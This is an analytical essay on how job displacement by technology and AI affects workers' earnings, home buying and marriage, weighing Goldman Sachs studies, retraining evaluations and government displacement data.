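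The Swedish and Norwegian results weaken the case that only layoffs matter. Charles and Stephens had far fewer couples than the Scandinavian researchers, and an 11% increase in a fairly rare event is easy to miss in a small sample. It is also possible that American couples in the 1970s and 1980s reacted differently. *When It Rains It Pours*, a US Census Bureau working paper, warns that research from those decades may not apply to recent marriages, because marriage and women's work have changed so much. It used American data from 2000 to 2012 and found that the effect of displacement on divorce varied among couples.

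An 11% increase in divorce would also explain only a small part of a large marriage gap. In the invented example, it would raise the number of people who had divorced from 16 to about 18, so the share married would fall by less than 2 points. Divorce would have to increase by almost a third to reduce the number of married people from 60 to 55 on its own. Many of the workers in Goldman's study were still single when they lost their jobs at 25 to 35. If Goldman's gap is substantial, it is probably mostly due to people marrying for the first time later or not at all.

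### Does job loss cause the marriage gap?

Goldman found a difference in marriage between two groups. Lichtenberg writes that this suggests the economic shock "ripples into their personal lives", but job loss is only one possible reason for the difference.

Marriage can also affect a man's work. Married men earn more than single men on average, and part of the reason may be that marriage itself helps. For instance, a husband may work harder once he has a family to support, or put in longer hours because his wife does more at home. A man who stays single for reasons other than losing a job would then have a weaker record at work and be more likely to be laid off when his employer cuts jobs.

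The same effect could mean that the marriage gap causes part of the earnings gap Goldman found. If a layoff prevents a man from marrying, he also misses any increase in earnings that marriage would have brought.

Differences in education could also produce a marriage gap. According to the Institute for Family Studies, 58% of college-educated Americans aged 18 to 55 are married, compared with 39% of those without a degree. If half of never-displaced workers had degrees but only 30% of technology-displaced workers did, the displaced group would be 3.8 percentage points less likely to be married even if job loss had no effect. The gap would probably be smaller among people in their thirties, because the 39% figure includes people too young to have finished college or married, such as 19-year-olds. Adjusting for education would remove this difference, and Goldman's economists may have done so.

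Studies of closures reduce the bias that arises when employers choose which workers to lay off, but they can't rule out that struggling firms attract different workers in the first place. Matching workers on earlier pay and education reduces that difference. A closure can also depress a whole town, so that some of its effect on marriage comes from falling house prices or unemployment among neighbors.

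A bigger limitation is that the closure studies of divorce begin with married couples, so they can't show whether losing a job makes a single person less likely to marry. The American studies of local areas suggest that men's job losses reduce marriage, while the Danish study of individuals found only a slight fall for men and a rise for women. I think job loss probably lowers men's chance of marrying, at least in the United States. For women, the evidence is too mixed to tell whether it raises or lowers the chance.

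Goldman's economists could use their own data to repeat the comparison with only people whose workplace had closed, separately for men and women. If the marriage gap disappeared in that group, selection would become the more likely explanation.

Even if job loss does lower the chance of being married, recovering financially might not reverse the effect. Anelli and colleagues describe two studies of energy booms that raised the pay of less-skilled men. Marriage rates rose during the Appalachian coal boom of the 1970s, but the more recent fracking boom increased births without increasing marriages. Changing social norms may explain the difference. If couples no longer feel they have to marry once they can afford a family, a displaced worker who recovers financially may still not marry.

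### Marriage and home buying

Marriage and home buying affect each other, so Goldman's two results may partly describe the same setback.

Two people can usually save for a home much faster than one. The displaced buyer in the earlier example had $12,000 after her layoff and could save $3,400 a year, so she needed another 8.2 years to reach $40,000. If she marries and her husband saves $3,000 a year towards the same home, they need about 4.4 years. If the layoff also delays the marriage, she faces the longer wait.

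A couple may also have to pay for the wedding and the down payment from the same savings. If the wedding costs her $10,000, that is almost three years of her saving. A couple who want to buy a home first may put off the wedding until they have the down payment, so a layoff that delays the purchase also delays the marriage.

These delays can reinforce each other. A displaced worker saves more slowly, so a couple waiting to own a home before they marry will buy and marry later. If they live apart until then, they pay two rents, which slows their saving further.

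Living together breaks much of this cycle, because an unmarried couple can also share rent and use both incomes to apply for a mortgage. The lower marriage rate should do little to delay displaced workers' home purchases if they mostly live with a partner instead of marrying, as the robot study suggests some do, but it should delay them much more if these workers are more often single.

Divorce also links the two results. If a couple with $40,000 of home equity sell their house and split the money equally, each gets at most $20,000 and has to qualify for a new mortgage on one income. Some divorced people will rent for years, and in a survey they would count as both unmarried and not owning a home.

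The press accounts do not show whether Mei and Rindels compared displaced and never-displaced people with the same marital status when they estimated the delay in home buying. If they did, the estimate excludes any effect that job loss has on home buying through marriage; otherwise, it includes that effect.

A lower chance of being married can explain only part of the drop in home buying after a job loss. The couples in Barnette's study stayed together and still had less wealth afterwards, which leaves less to put towards a home.

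## What makes the losses larger or smaller

The earnings gap of nearly 10 points in Goldman's study is an average, and some workers displaced by technology lost much more than others. Mei and Rindels found larger losses among people who lost their jobs in a recession. Losses were smaller for people who were young, had a college education, lived in a city, had spent less time with their employer or went through retraining. The press accounts give these comparisons only for work and pay, so they do not show whether a recession also lengthens the delay in buying a home or whether a degree protects a displaced worker's chance of marrying.

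### Losing a job in a recession

Workers displaced by technology take a month longer to find a job than other displaced workers, and a recession adds about three weeks to that gap, according to Lichtenberg. A recession also widens the gap between the two groups by about 5 percentage points for both the risk of becoming unemployed again and the risk of leaving the labor force (neither working nor looking for work).

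These figures compare technology-displaced workers with other displaced workers, who also tend to search for longer in a recession. A recession therefore probably adds more than three weeks to a technology-displaced worker's job search. Even three weeks' pay on a $50,000 salary is nearly $2,900, most of what the displaced buyer in the earlier example can save in a year.

Routine jobs also disappear mostly during recessions. Jaimovich and Siu (2020) found in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* that essentially all of the fall in routine employment over about 35 years happened during economic downturns.

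One likely reason is that companies lose less business by switching to new technology during a recession. Suppose an insurance office could replace ten filing clerks with a computer system, but the switch would disrupt its work for two months. In a good year, the office would lose a lot of business in those months, so its managers put off the change. In a recession, the office has less business to lose, and its managers are looking for savings. When customers return, the office has the system and doesn't need the clerks back.

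NBER's *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, which summarizes an earlier version of the research, adds that high-skill and low-skill jobs either don't decline in recessions or soon recover. A laid-off engineer or cleaner can therefore wait for similar work to return, but a filing clerk may have to find another occupation.

Jaimovich and Siu's finding is about the total number of routine jobs, which can also fall because firms don't replace people who leave. Many layoffs happen in good years. But if Goldman's technology-displaced workers lost their jobs in recessions more often than other displaced workers did, some of the 5-point earnings gap comes from when they lost their jobs. The year effects in the standard regression would not remove this part of the gap, because a recession does more lasting harm to people who lose their jobs in it than to everyone else. To remove it, Mei and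 Rindels would have to compare people from both groups who lost their jobs in the same year.

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to measure the lasting loss of earnings after mass layoffs at firms with 50 or more employees. They studied men aged 50 or under who had worked for the same employer for at least three years. Relative to similar men who kept their jobs, those laid off in an expansion lost 25% of their old earnings in the first year, and those laid off in a recession lost 39%. Ten to twenty years later, the losses were still about 10% for men laid off in an expansion and 15% to 20% for those laid off in a recession.

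Over 20 years, the men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if the national unemployment rate was below 6% when they lost their jobs, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. For someone who had earned $50,000 a year, that is $70,000 or $140,000. These totals discount later losses by 5% a year because money is worth more now than later. For example, $1,000 lost after ten years counts as about $610.

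The men who lost jobs in recessions started further behind and did not catch up when the economy improved, because earnings recovered at about the same pace in both groups. *The consequences of job displacement for U.S. workers* (Bahn and Sanchez Cumming, 2021) gives several reasons for the worse start: in a recession, employers hire fewer people, offer lower wages and ask for more qualifications. The extra qualifications are probably a particular problem for workers displaced by technology, whose skills may already fall short of what employers want.

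The dollar figures are too high for someone laid off from a first or second job at 27, who has less to lose than a man with years of steady employment at a large firm. The ratio of losses in a recession to losses at other times may be a better guide. Neither Lichtenberg nor Wallace says how much a recession adds to the ten-year earnings loss in Goldman's data, but a loss up to twice as large would be consistent with Davis and von Wachter's findings.

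### Age, education, place and tenure

Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much in earnings over the decade as other workers displaced by technology. Lichtenberg lists the three groups together, but the figure probably applies to each separately. Because the groups overlap, the reductions shouldn't be compounded for a worker who belongs to more than one. It is also unclear what age counts as "younger".

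Lichtenberg's explanation is that these workers changed occupations more readily and moved into more analytical work. Younger workers have more reason to retrain, since a 28-year-old typist who becomes an accountant has nearly 40 years to benefit, while a 58-year-old has perhaps seven. A degree can qualify someone for many occupations, and a city has more kinds of employers within commuting distance.

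A study of federal employment programs offers some evidence that place matters. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, scored participants on whether their pay rose and their work became less routine. Among the local economic conditions they examined, population density best predicted a good score, which they take as a sign that having many other jobs nearby helps. But a participant's previous occupation was a far better predictor than any local condition.

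Wallace reports that workers who had spent fewer years with their employer also did better. Davis and von Wachter similarly found that men with three to five years' tenure had slightly smaller losses than men with six or more. Someone with 20 years at one firm has more seniority pay to lose and more knowledge that is useful only there. Young workers have had less time to build up tenure, so Goldman's age and tenure results may largely be the same finding.

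Young workers' losses are still substantial. Davis and von Wachter cite research showing that the losses last more than 20 years when young workers are compared with people of a similar age who kept their jobs. Younger men lost less from each mass layoff between 1980 and 2005, but they were more likely to be laid off in one.

### Why younger workers can still buy and marry later

Young workers recovered best, but Goldman also found that people displaced at 25 to 35 bought homes later and were less likely to be married. These results use different comparisons. The earnings result compares younger technology-displaced workers with older ones, while the marriage result, and probably the housing result, compares young displaced workers with people who never lost a job. Young workers can therefore lose less than older ones and still fall well behind people their age who stayed employed.

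Age at the time of the job loss also matters. A 52-year-old who married at 28 and bought a house at 31 may lose a great deal of money after a layoff, and in the worst case her home or her marriage, but the layoff can't delay events that happened more than 20 years ago. It could delay both marriage and home buying for a 30-year-old who is single and renting.

Even a much smaller loss can delay a first home purchase. If the layoff in the earlier example had used up half as much of the buyer's savings and slowed her later saving by half as much, she would still have bought about a year and a half late. In the earlier example of weddings delayed by two years, the gap was wide at age 30 but small by 40.

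The flexibility that helps young workers' earnings could also delay home buying and marriage. Someone who changes occupation may spend months studying without a full wage, and FHA lenders then want extra proof that the new income is stable. A better job in another city can separate a couple who were planning to marry. City workers also tend to face higher house prices, so even a smaller loss of earnings can delay a purchase by years. The public results can't confirm these possible explanations.

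Lichtenberg reports the housing and marriage results only for people displaced at 25 to 35, so they don't show whether young workers' family lives suffer more than older workers' do. Some older workers may have lost homes or divorced. Perhaps many of the young workers moved into better jobs and bought homes on schedule, while a smaller number never recovered and account for most of the average delay.

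### Who chooses to retrain

Workers who took a vocational or technical program within three years of losing their jobs had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the following decade and were 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again. On a starting salary of $50,000, the extra growth comes to $1,000 a year by the tenth year. It would close about a fifth of the 10-point gap in wage growth with never-displaced workers.

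Mei and Rindels write that people who retrain often move up to jobs with "higher abstract content", which call for more advanced skills. Even if so, the training may not be the reason. Jacobs (2025), in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, points out that people who sign up may be more willing to take the initiative, which would help them find good jobs anyway. People with savings or a working partner can also better afford to spend months in class.

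Selection can also make training look less helpful than it is. A worker who gets a good offer in the first month has no reason to enroll, so trainees include many people who were struggling to find work. The true effect on wages could therefore be larger or smaller than 2 points. The 10-point difference in unemployment probably overstates the benefit, because people with good health and reliable childcare are more likely both to finish a course and to keep their next job.

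Another problem with studies that compare people's pay before and after training is that people often enroll after an unusually bad spell, and their earnings would partly recover without any training. Economists call this drop in earnings before training the Ashenfelter dip. A worker who normally earns $3,000 a month, earns $1,500 just before a course and then earns $3,000 after it seems to have doubled her pay, though she has only returned to her usual earnings.

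### What studies of federal programs found

A randomized trial avoids these problems because chance decides who is offered training. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports on a national trial with more than 35,000 participants in 28 randomly selected areas. One group could receive federally funded training and help from staff, such as career counseling. A second group could receive the staff help but no funded training for 15 months, and a third could use only the basic services open to everyone.

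Over 30 months, the group offered training earned no more than the group offered only staff help. This is weak evidence about the effect of training itself, because half of the first group enrolled in some kind of training, but so did 41% of the second, many of whom found another way to pay for it. If training raised each additional trainee's earnings by $1,000 a quarter, the average for the whole group would rise by only $90, which a study could easily miss.

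Staff help had clearer benefits. In administrative records, the group that received it earned $3,300 more over three years than the group that received only basic services. In surveys, the difference was $7,100 over 30 months. The administrative figure is probably more reliable because it covers every participant and doesn't depend on memory, although it leaves out some work, such as self-employment. Either gain is surprisingly large for an average of 27 extra minutes of one-on-one help, plus more workshops and skills assessments.

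The trial's participants were also probably in a weaker position than many of the workers in Goldman's study. About a quarter of the participants had not worked in the previous five years. Thirty months is also too short to test whether training helps workers over a decade.

*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, a Census Bureau working paper, examines Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program that offers displaced workers incentives to retrain and longer unemployment benefits. Government investigators decide which cases qualify, and some are more lenient than others. Cases are assigned to investigators almost at random, so workers with a lenient investigator should resemble those with a strict one, except that more of them get help. Among 300,000 workers, those who won approval earned $50,000 more in total over ten years.

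This gain is far larger than Goldman's. An extra 2 points of wage growth, spread evenly over the decade, would be worth only about $5,000 in total to someone who started on $50,000 a year. But some of the $50,000 gain may have come from the longer benefits, which gave people time to train or to wait for a better job. A ten-year total also doesn't show that these workers were still earning more in the tenth year.

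Jacobs describes another study of the same program. It matched participants with similar displaced workers and found that, four years after losing their jobs, participants still earned slightly less than the matched workers. People give up pay while they train, so a four-year study includes most of the cost but only some of the benefit. The matching may also have missed differences between the groups. The ten-year study is better evidence because it is less affected by both problems.

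Even effective training programs may be too small to make up for the losses from a layoff. Jacobs and Canedy estimate that the federal government spends about $500 million a year on training vouchers for around 200,000 people, or $2,500 each. Davis and von Wachter's results imply that a $50,000 earner loses $70,000 over the long run, even when unemployment is low. The training would have to return 28 times its cost to cover that loss. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, also argues that public training programs are too modest to offset much of displaced workers' long-term losses.

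### Retraining people from AI-exposed occupations

In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied people in federal job training programs who came from occupations in which AI could do many of the tasks. Customer service representative, cashier and office clerk were among their most common previous jobs (Harvard Gazette, 2025). On average, the trainees earned about $1,470 more per quarter than matched people who had received only help with finding a job. Those who trained for work highly exposed to AI gained 29% less than those who pursued more general training.

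In a later version of the paper, Hyman and colleagues found that the return for workers from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to moves into less exposed occupations.

A gain of $3,000 a quarter is $12,000 a year, or about 30% of what the average trainee in the first version earned before the program. A return this large is a reason for caution. Caseworkers decide who receives training, and they may choose the people most likely to succeed. The first version also included only people with earnings in each of the three quarters before the program and the three quarters after it, so it left out anyone who trained and then couldn't find a job.

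The first version also found that training helped most when employers were short of workers. If so, it would help least in a recession, when routine jobs disappear fastest. But the evidence is mixed. Hyman and colleagues cite a review of more than 200 evaluations that suggests training programs work better when jobs are scarce.

Jacobs and Canedy are more doubtful that federal programs move people out of vulnerable work. Only about 5% of the roughly 23 million periods of participation they analyzed included formal training. Where the records were complete, 27% of participants returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. About three-quarters of trainees earned more afterwards, but only 39% moved into work with fewer routine mental tasks and 29% into work with fewer routine manual ones. Jacobs and Canedy think much of the rise in pay was a recovery from unusually low earnings.

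This is less encouraging than Mei and Rindels' account of retrained workers moving into better jobs. However, most of the federal trainees had low incomes, and Jacobs and Canedy could follow them for only a year after they left the program.

The two studies of federal trainees also measure vulnerability differently. Jacobs and Canedy measured how routine a job is, while Hyman and colleagues measured how much of it AI could do. Someone who leaves a packing line to write advertising copy has moved to work that is less routine but more exposed to AI. Jacobs and Canedy would count the less routine work as progress in itself. Hyman and colleagues would count the move as successful AI retraining only if the new job also paid more.

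Apprenticeships had the best results in Jacobs and Canedy's data, although they made up just 2% of federal training in 2023–24 and may attract unusually capable people. They also pay a wage, which could matter a lot to someone saving for a home. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example has $12,000 left after her layoff and trains full time for five months, about the typical length in the national trial. If she again spends $2,000 a month more than her benefits, she uses up $10,000 of that.

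Goldman's 2 percentage points of extra wage growth would bring her about $4,000 after tax over ten years. Another layoff like the first would cost her $8,000, so lowering the chance of one by 10 percentage points would save her $800 on average. Even if she saves the whole gain, she ends the decade with better pay but about $5,000 less for a down payment than if she had gone straight back to work.

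## Whether the findings apply to workers displaced by AI

The findings of Goldman's April study apply to workers displaced by AI only if AI, like earlier technology, makes their skills less valuable and leaves them with worse jobs to move into.

Headlines presented the findings as effects of "losing your job to AI". The OECD's *AI-Driven Job Displacement Causes Lasting Socioeconomic Harm in the US*, an entry in its database of harms from AI, classifies them as an "AI Incident" on the grounds that they are evidence of "realized harm rather than potential harm". An AI system generated this text, and a notice on the page warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view. The harm was real, but AI did not cause it. The ten-year results can cover only people who lost their jobs by about 2014, eight years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

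### Goldman's October follow-up

Goldman has since published some results on recent layoffs. On 29 October 2026, Mei reported on people displaced since 2025 from AI-exposed occupations, meaning those in which current AI could do a large share of the tasks. They had taken about one month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and a year after the job loss they were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed. According to Lichtenberg, Mei called these effects "comparable in magnitude" to those of earlier technologies.

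Older workers again had more trouble. Those aged 35 and over from AI-exposed jobs returned to full-time work about five weeks later than other displaced workers, compared with about three weeks later for those under 35. The younger group also held fewer temporary jobs before returning to full-time work and were less likely to need a second job alongside it. Mei called this encouraging but cautioned that it was too early to judge differences by education or place.

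Mei analyzed more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025, using the Displaced Worker Supplement, the government survey that Braxton and Taska also used. If the job losses were spread evenly over those ten years, only about 1,500 of these people lost a job in 2025, and only some of them had worked in AI-exposed occupations. Splitting that smaller group by age leaves perhaps a few hundred people in each group, so the two-week difference between older and younger workers could easily be due to chance.

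The interviews also came soon after some of the job losses. They took place in January 2026 and covered jobs lost through the end of December 2025, so someone laid off in November had been looking for work for about two months. If Mei averaged only the searches that had ended, the extra month is an underestimate, because it leaves out people who were still looking. Only people who lost a job at the very start of 2025 had reached the one-year mark, so the one-year result for everyone else must come from later information or a statistical estimate.

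### What the government found

In August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own results from the same survey in *Worker Displacement* (2026). The bureau reported that 7.4 million Americans were displaced from 2023 through 2025, up 1.2 million from the previous survey, which covered 2021 through 2023. Most of the detailed figures cover the 3.3 million who had been with their employer for at least three years. Of these, 66.1% had a job again by January 2026, almost the same share as two years earlier.

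Pay after displacement looks worse than in the previous survey. Among those who had lost one full-time job and found another, about 49% were earning at least as much as they used to, down from about 62%. Lichtenberg presents this as the pay loss already appearing in broader data. But the figures cover displaced workers from every occupation, and they don't seem to be adjusted for inflation. Wages and prices both rose unusually fast in 2021–23, which made it easier to match an old salary in dollars even if it bought less. The end of that period probably explains some of the drop.

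The results by industry give little support to the idea that AI is the main reason people cannot find work again.

| Industry of the lost job | Long-tenured workers displaced, 2023–25 | Employed in January 2026 | Unemployed in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 3,324,000 | 66.1% | 18.3% |
| Professional and technical services | 389,000 | 59.4% | 31.0% |
| Finance | 152,000 | 59.2% | 30.9% |
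| Information | 108,000 | 76.8% | 8.1% |
| Manufacturing | 642,000 | 68.6% | 13.5% |

People from finance and from professional and technical services, where much of the work is exposed to AI, had unusually high unemployment. But people from the information industry, which includes publishing and telecommunications, did better than average. These estimates come from small samples. The monthly survey reaches about 60,000 households, or roughly one in 2,200, so the figure of 108,000 information workers is based on about 50 respondents.

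Most of the pattern disappears when people are grouped by occupation. The share back in work was 65.3% for managers and professionals, 69.2% for sales and office workers, and 65.2% for service workers, and the Bureau found little difference among them. However, unemployment rose to 20.4% among people displaced from professional occupations. These figures do not contradict Mei's result, which concerns the most recent layoffs and a narrower set of occupations, but the effect is too weak to stand out in the broad totals.

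### An AI-exposed job can disappear for other reasons

Interviewers for the government survey accept three reasons for displacement: the workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position. They do not ask whether technology was responsible. A customer service agent whose employer went bankrupt after poor Christmas sales therefore counts as displaced from an AI-exposed occupation. Similarly, a clerk at a bankrupt firm could count as displaced by technology in the April study.

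Many programmers and designers may have lost jobs because technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, or because higher interest rates made new projects expensive. If these conditions also slowed hiring in the same occupations, people would have taken longer to find work even without AI. Mei's sample goes back to 2016, so it could show whether people displaced from these occupations in 2017 already took a month longer than others to find work. If they did, AI can't be the cause of the extra month.

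Companies' own explanations do not settle whether AI caused their layoffs. Brookings points out that a chief executive would rather credit AI for layoffs than admit to hiring too many people. The number of job cuts that employers blamed on AI also changes too quickly to be a good measure of what AI can do. Lichtenberg reports that it reached a record 38,579 in May 2026 and fell to 1,265 by October. AI did not become less capable during those months, so the count must depend heavily on a few large announcements and on which reasons companies prefer to give.

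Some people lose their jobs because of AI even though AI cannot do their work. A software company might lay off 200 salespeople to pay for computer chips, for example. Andy Challenger, whose firm counts announced job cuts, said in April that the money for those roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs. The salespeople's skills would still be worth as much to other employers, so occupational downgrading should affect them less than it affected the glass blowers. They may recover more like workers displaced for reasons other than technology.

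### Where the comparison with earlier technology is strongest

The historical results probably apply best to office clerks and customer service representatives. The economist Daron Acemoglu, interviewed for a Goldman Sachs podcast, considers routine mental work the most vulnerable to AI at present. He estimates that eight or nine million Americans work in customer service and back-office jobs. Much of their work resembles that of typists and file clerks in earlier decades, and displaced clerks today have a similar problem in that other employers are buying the same software.

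Brookings argues more broadly for looking at the past because, even if AI changes the economy in a completely new way, workers may move from old jobs to new ones much as they have before. The mix of occupations has changed over the past three years at about the same pace as it did after the commercial arrival of computers in 1984 and the internet in 1996.

Clerical jobs are also spread across the country, as the typists' were. A laid-off clerk may therefore find other employers nearby, and a whole town is less likely to decline, which matters for both home buying and marriage. Autor and colleagues found that marriage fell in places where many men lost factory work together, so their estimates are a poor guide to what happens when an insurance company in a large city lays off 50 claims processors.

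### Where it is weakest

College-educated workers lost about half as much as others in the April study, largely because they moved into more analytical work. AI can do some of that work too, so a degree may offer less protection than it used to. A bookkeeper who lost her job to accounting software in 1995 could train as a financial analyst, but a financial analyst displaced today may find that AI has also reduced demand for the jobs one step up. Evan Tylenda, an analyst quoted by Goldman Sachs, warns that displaced knowledge workers may be poorly suited to the work most in demand.

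But well-paid workers are more likely to have savings to live on, so they are less likely to use up their down payment after a layoff. A larger salary can be harder to replace, though, and someone saving for an expensive home near a high-paying job needs a large income to qualify for the mortgage. It is hard to predict whether their delay in buying would be longer or shorter than it was for typists.

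AI will also often take over only part of a job, and the effect on pay depends on which part. The economist Neil Thompson gives two examples on the Goldman podcast. Satellite navigation took over the hardest part of a taxi driver's work, knowing the streets, so many more people could drive for a living and wages fell. Spell-checkers took over the easiest part of proofreading. Fewer people were skilled enough for the remaining work, but those who kept proofreading earned more.

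The April study would capture these two cases differently. Proofreaders are on Goldman's October list of occupations that technology hit hard, because their numbers fell. Drivers would not appear on a list of shrinking occupations, although technology lowered their pay. If AI mainly lowers pay rather than cutting jobs, by letting more people do work that used to require an expert, a study of displaced workers will miss much of the damage. The people affected would still have jobs but earn less, and they could also buy homes later.

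The biggest unknown is how quickly AI will displace workers. Joseph Briggs of Goldman expects it to displace about 15 million American workers over ten years, or 1.5 million a year. The government survey implies that about 2.5 million a year are being displaced now, for all reasons. If the 15 million lost their jobs over three years instead, and all of those losses were in addition to the current number, total displacement would triple to 7.5 million a year. Many more people would compete for each opening, and the April results would probably be too optimistic.

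Thompson thinks employers will take much longer to adopt AI than its rapid improvement suggests, because they first have to give it the right information, make it reliable enough and find that it saves money. He says employers automated only a fraction of the routine tasks that people in the 1980s could imagine automating. He compares AI to a rising tide that workers can see coming, which gives them some chance to prepare. But AI's abilities have continued to advance quickly, so workers may not have long, and his argument is better evidence that the effect will be delayed than that it will be small.

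### Young people who are never hired

Young displaced workers recovered best in the historical data and seem to be doing so again. But AI may be harming many young people before they have a job. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. Their main sample covered the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and included 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

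They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up or take over and divided them into five groups. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while employment in the other three grew by about 10%. This left employment in the exposed groups about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. A year earlier, this gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

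Most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, and less of it from separations, which include layoffs and resignations. Graduates who are never hired fall outside both Goldman studies of displaced workers. In a design like Goldman's, they could even end up in the comparison group, because they have never been displaced from a job. If they marry and buy homes late because they have little money, the comparison group's outcomes will be worse, and the measured effect of displacement will shrink. Researchers would have to require some work history to avoid this.

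The closest historical evidence on these graduates is the Zillow study, which linked finishing college in a recession to lower homeownership for years afterwards.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the 19% gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Exposed and unexposed occupations also had somewhat different trends before ChatGPT. Economists at the New York Fed, quoted by the Miami Herald, found that job postings in exposed occupations were already falling behind before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom started the decline.

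Those explanations fit less well with what happened later. The gap kept growing through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. It was also concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people use it mostly to help with their own work. AI probably caused part of the gap, but the payroll data cannot show how much.

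### The case that little has happened yet

Several economists doubt that AI has displaced many workers. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, reports that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. If AI were putting many people out of work, unemployment should have risen more in the most exposed occupations.

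The brief also cites a large Danish study in which AI changed how workers spent their time but not their employment, hours or pay. In US Census Bureau data, only 5% of firms reported any effect on employment, and as many reported gains as losses. Another study found that employment at firms grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI, though companies that are already growing may be the most likely to adopt it.

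Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that there has been no widespread displacement. In their data, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% overall. Richardson updated the series in July, in *Canaries Dashboard*, and found that growth in highly exposed occupations had nearly stopped. Employment in them was up by 0.1% on a year earlier, compared with 1.1% in the least exposed occupations.

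AI can have a weak effect on total employment and still severely affect the people who lose jobs to it. The April study estimated how much each displaced worker lost, while these studies estimate how many such workers there are. If AI has displaced only 50,000 people so far, each of them may still face ten years of lower earnings. The sceptics' evidence matters more for the October follow-up, because if AI has caused few layoffs, most people in Mei's AI-exposed group probably lost their jobs for other reasons.

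Brookings notes that researchers' rankings of "exposed" occupations differ, and that several clerical occupations rank high for what AI could do but low for how much their workers use it. A study that ranked occupations by actual AI use might therefore put different people in the AI-displaced group and get a different result.

More recent signs are less reassuring. Sarah Dong, another Goldman economist, wrote in December that AI's effect on the labor market had "become increasingly visible in recent months", as Wilkins reports. She saw this effect mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology. These are small parts of the economy, so heavy losses there would barely change the national unemployment rate.

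### Goldman's forecast and the next recession

Goldman has raised its displacement forecast from the 6% to 7% of workers that much of the April coverage cited. Lichtenberg (2026) traces the change in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. Briggs and Dong gave the earlier figure in August 2025, with a range of 3% to 14%. By June 2026, Briggs had raised it to about 9%. In a note on 22 October, he wrote that up to 9% could be displaced and that slower hiring would reduce employment by another 3%.

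All of these estimates assume that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%. Briggs combined that assumption with how many workers past productivity gains displaced. A result of 9% implies that each 1% gain displaces about 0.6% of workers. The forecast therefore depends on the same comparison with earlier technology as the April study, so it isn't independent evidence that the comparison is right.

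The forecast also uses a broader idea of displacement. On the podcast, Briggs described 15 million people "leaving or being displaced" from their jobs and moving to new ones. Some of them would leave for a better job before their employer cut their old one. Applying the April study's 10-point earnings gap, or any effect on home buying and marriage, to all 15 million would therefore overstate the damage.

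Acemoglu expects a smaller effect, with net job losses below 2% to 4% over the next five years. His figure subtracts new jobs from lost ones and Briggs's 9% does not, so the two estimates are closer than they look. Briggs expects the economy to create enough new jobs eventually, and unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point in any single year.

Briggs and Goldman's US economists think many of the layoffs won't happen until a recession. Across the 25 occupations on Goldman's October list, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose. If unemployment went from 4% to 7%, an occupation with 100,000 workers would lose about 12,000 more jobs over five years than if unemployment stayed at 4%.

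No recession has yet tested whether the findings apply to workers displaced by AI. Goldman's economists describe a "low-hire, low-fire" job market, which they expect to last another year before AI displacement grows (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). Monthly layoffs were about 1% of payrolls in September, and the economists do not forecast a recession for 2027.

If they are right about the timing, the people in Mei's October sample lost their jobs under comparatively mild conditions. In the April study, workers displaced in a recession fared considerably worse, and they would also be seeking mortgages when lenders are cautious. So the October results could match the historical average for now and still understate what most workers displaced by AI will go through.

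### Home buying and marriage

It is too soon to tell whether people displaced from AI-exposed jobs are buying homes later or marrying less. The buyer in the earlier example, laid off after five years of saving, would not have bought for another five years anyway, so nobody could see the layoff's effect on her purchase until then.

The small sample makes the problem worse. Suppose researchers found 200 young renters displaced from AI-exposed jobs and 200 displaced from other jobs, and that 7% of the first group and 10% of the second bought a home within two years. With so few purchases, the difference of 3 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points in either direction, so researchers could not distinguish a real effect of this size from chance.

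The marriage finding in particular may depend on which workers AI displaces. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that women are more exposed to AI than men on average. The American evidence that job loss reduces marriage is mostly about men's jobs, and Danish women who faced import competition became more likely to marry. If AI displaces mainly women, job loss could reduce marriage less than in the past, or even increase it. This is a guess based on other kinds of job loss, and American women have much less income support than the Danish women did.

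Fear of losing a job to AI could also lead people who keep their jobs to put off buying a home. The French study of the layoff tax found that less job security alone made workers less likely to buy. If a large share of office workers now feel insecure because of AI and delay buying, a comparison of displaced and never-displaced workers would show only a small gap, because both groups would be buying late. The comparison would then miss most of AI's effect on housing.

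Surveys of people's plans can measure this fear but not its consequences. The Redfin survey did not single out AI, and some of the workers who said they were delaying a major purchase may have bought a home by now. Researchers could test the effect better by recording how worried people are about AI, then checking property and marriage records a few years later and comparing people with similar incomes in occupations more and less exposed to AI.

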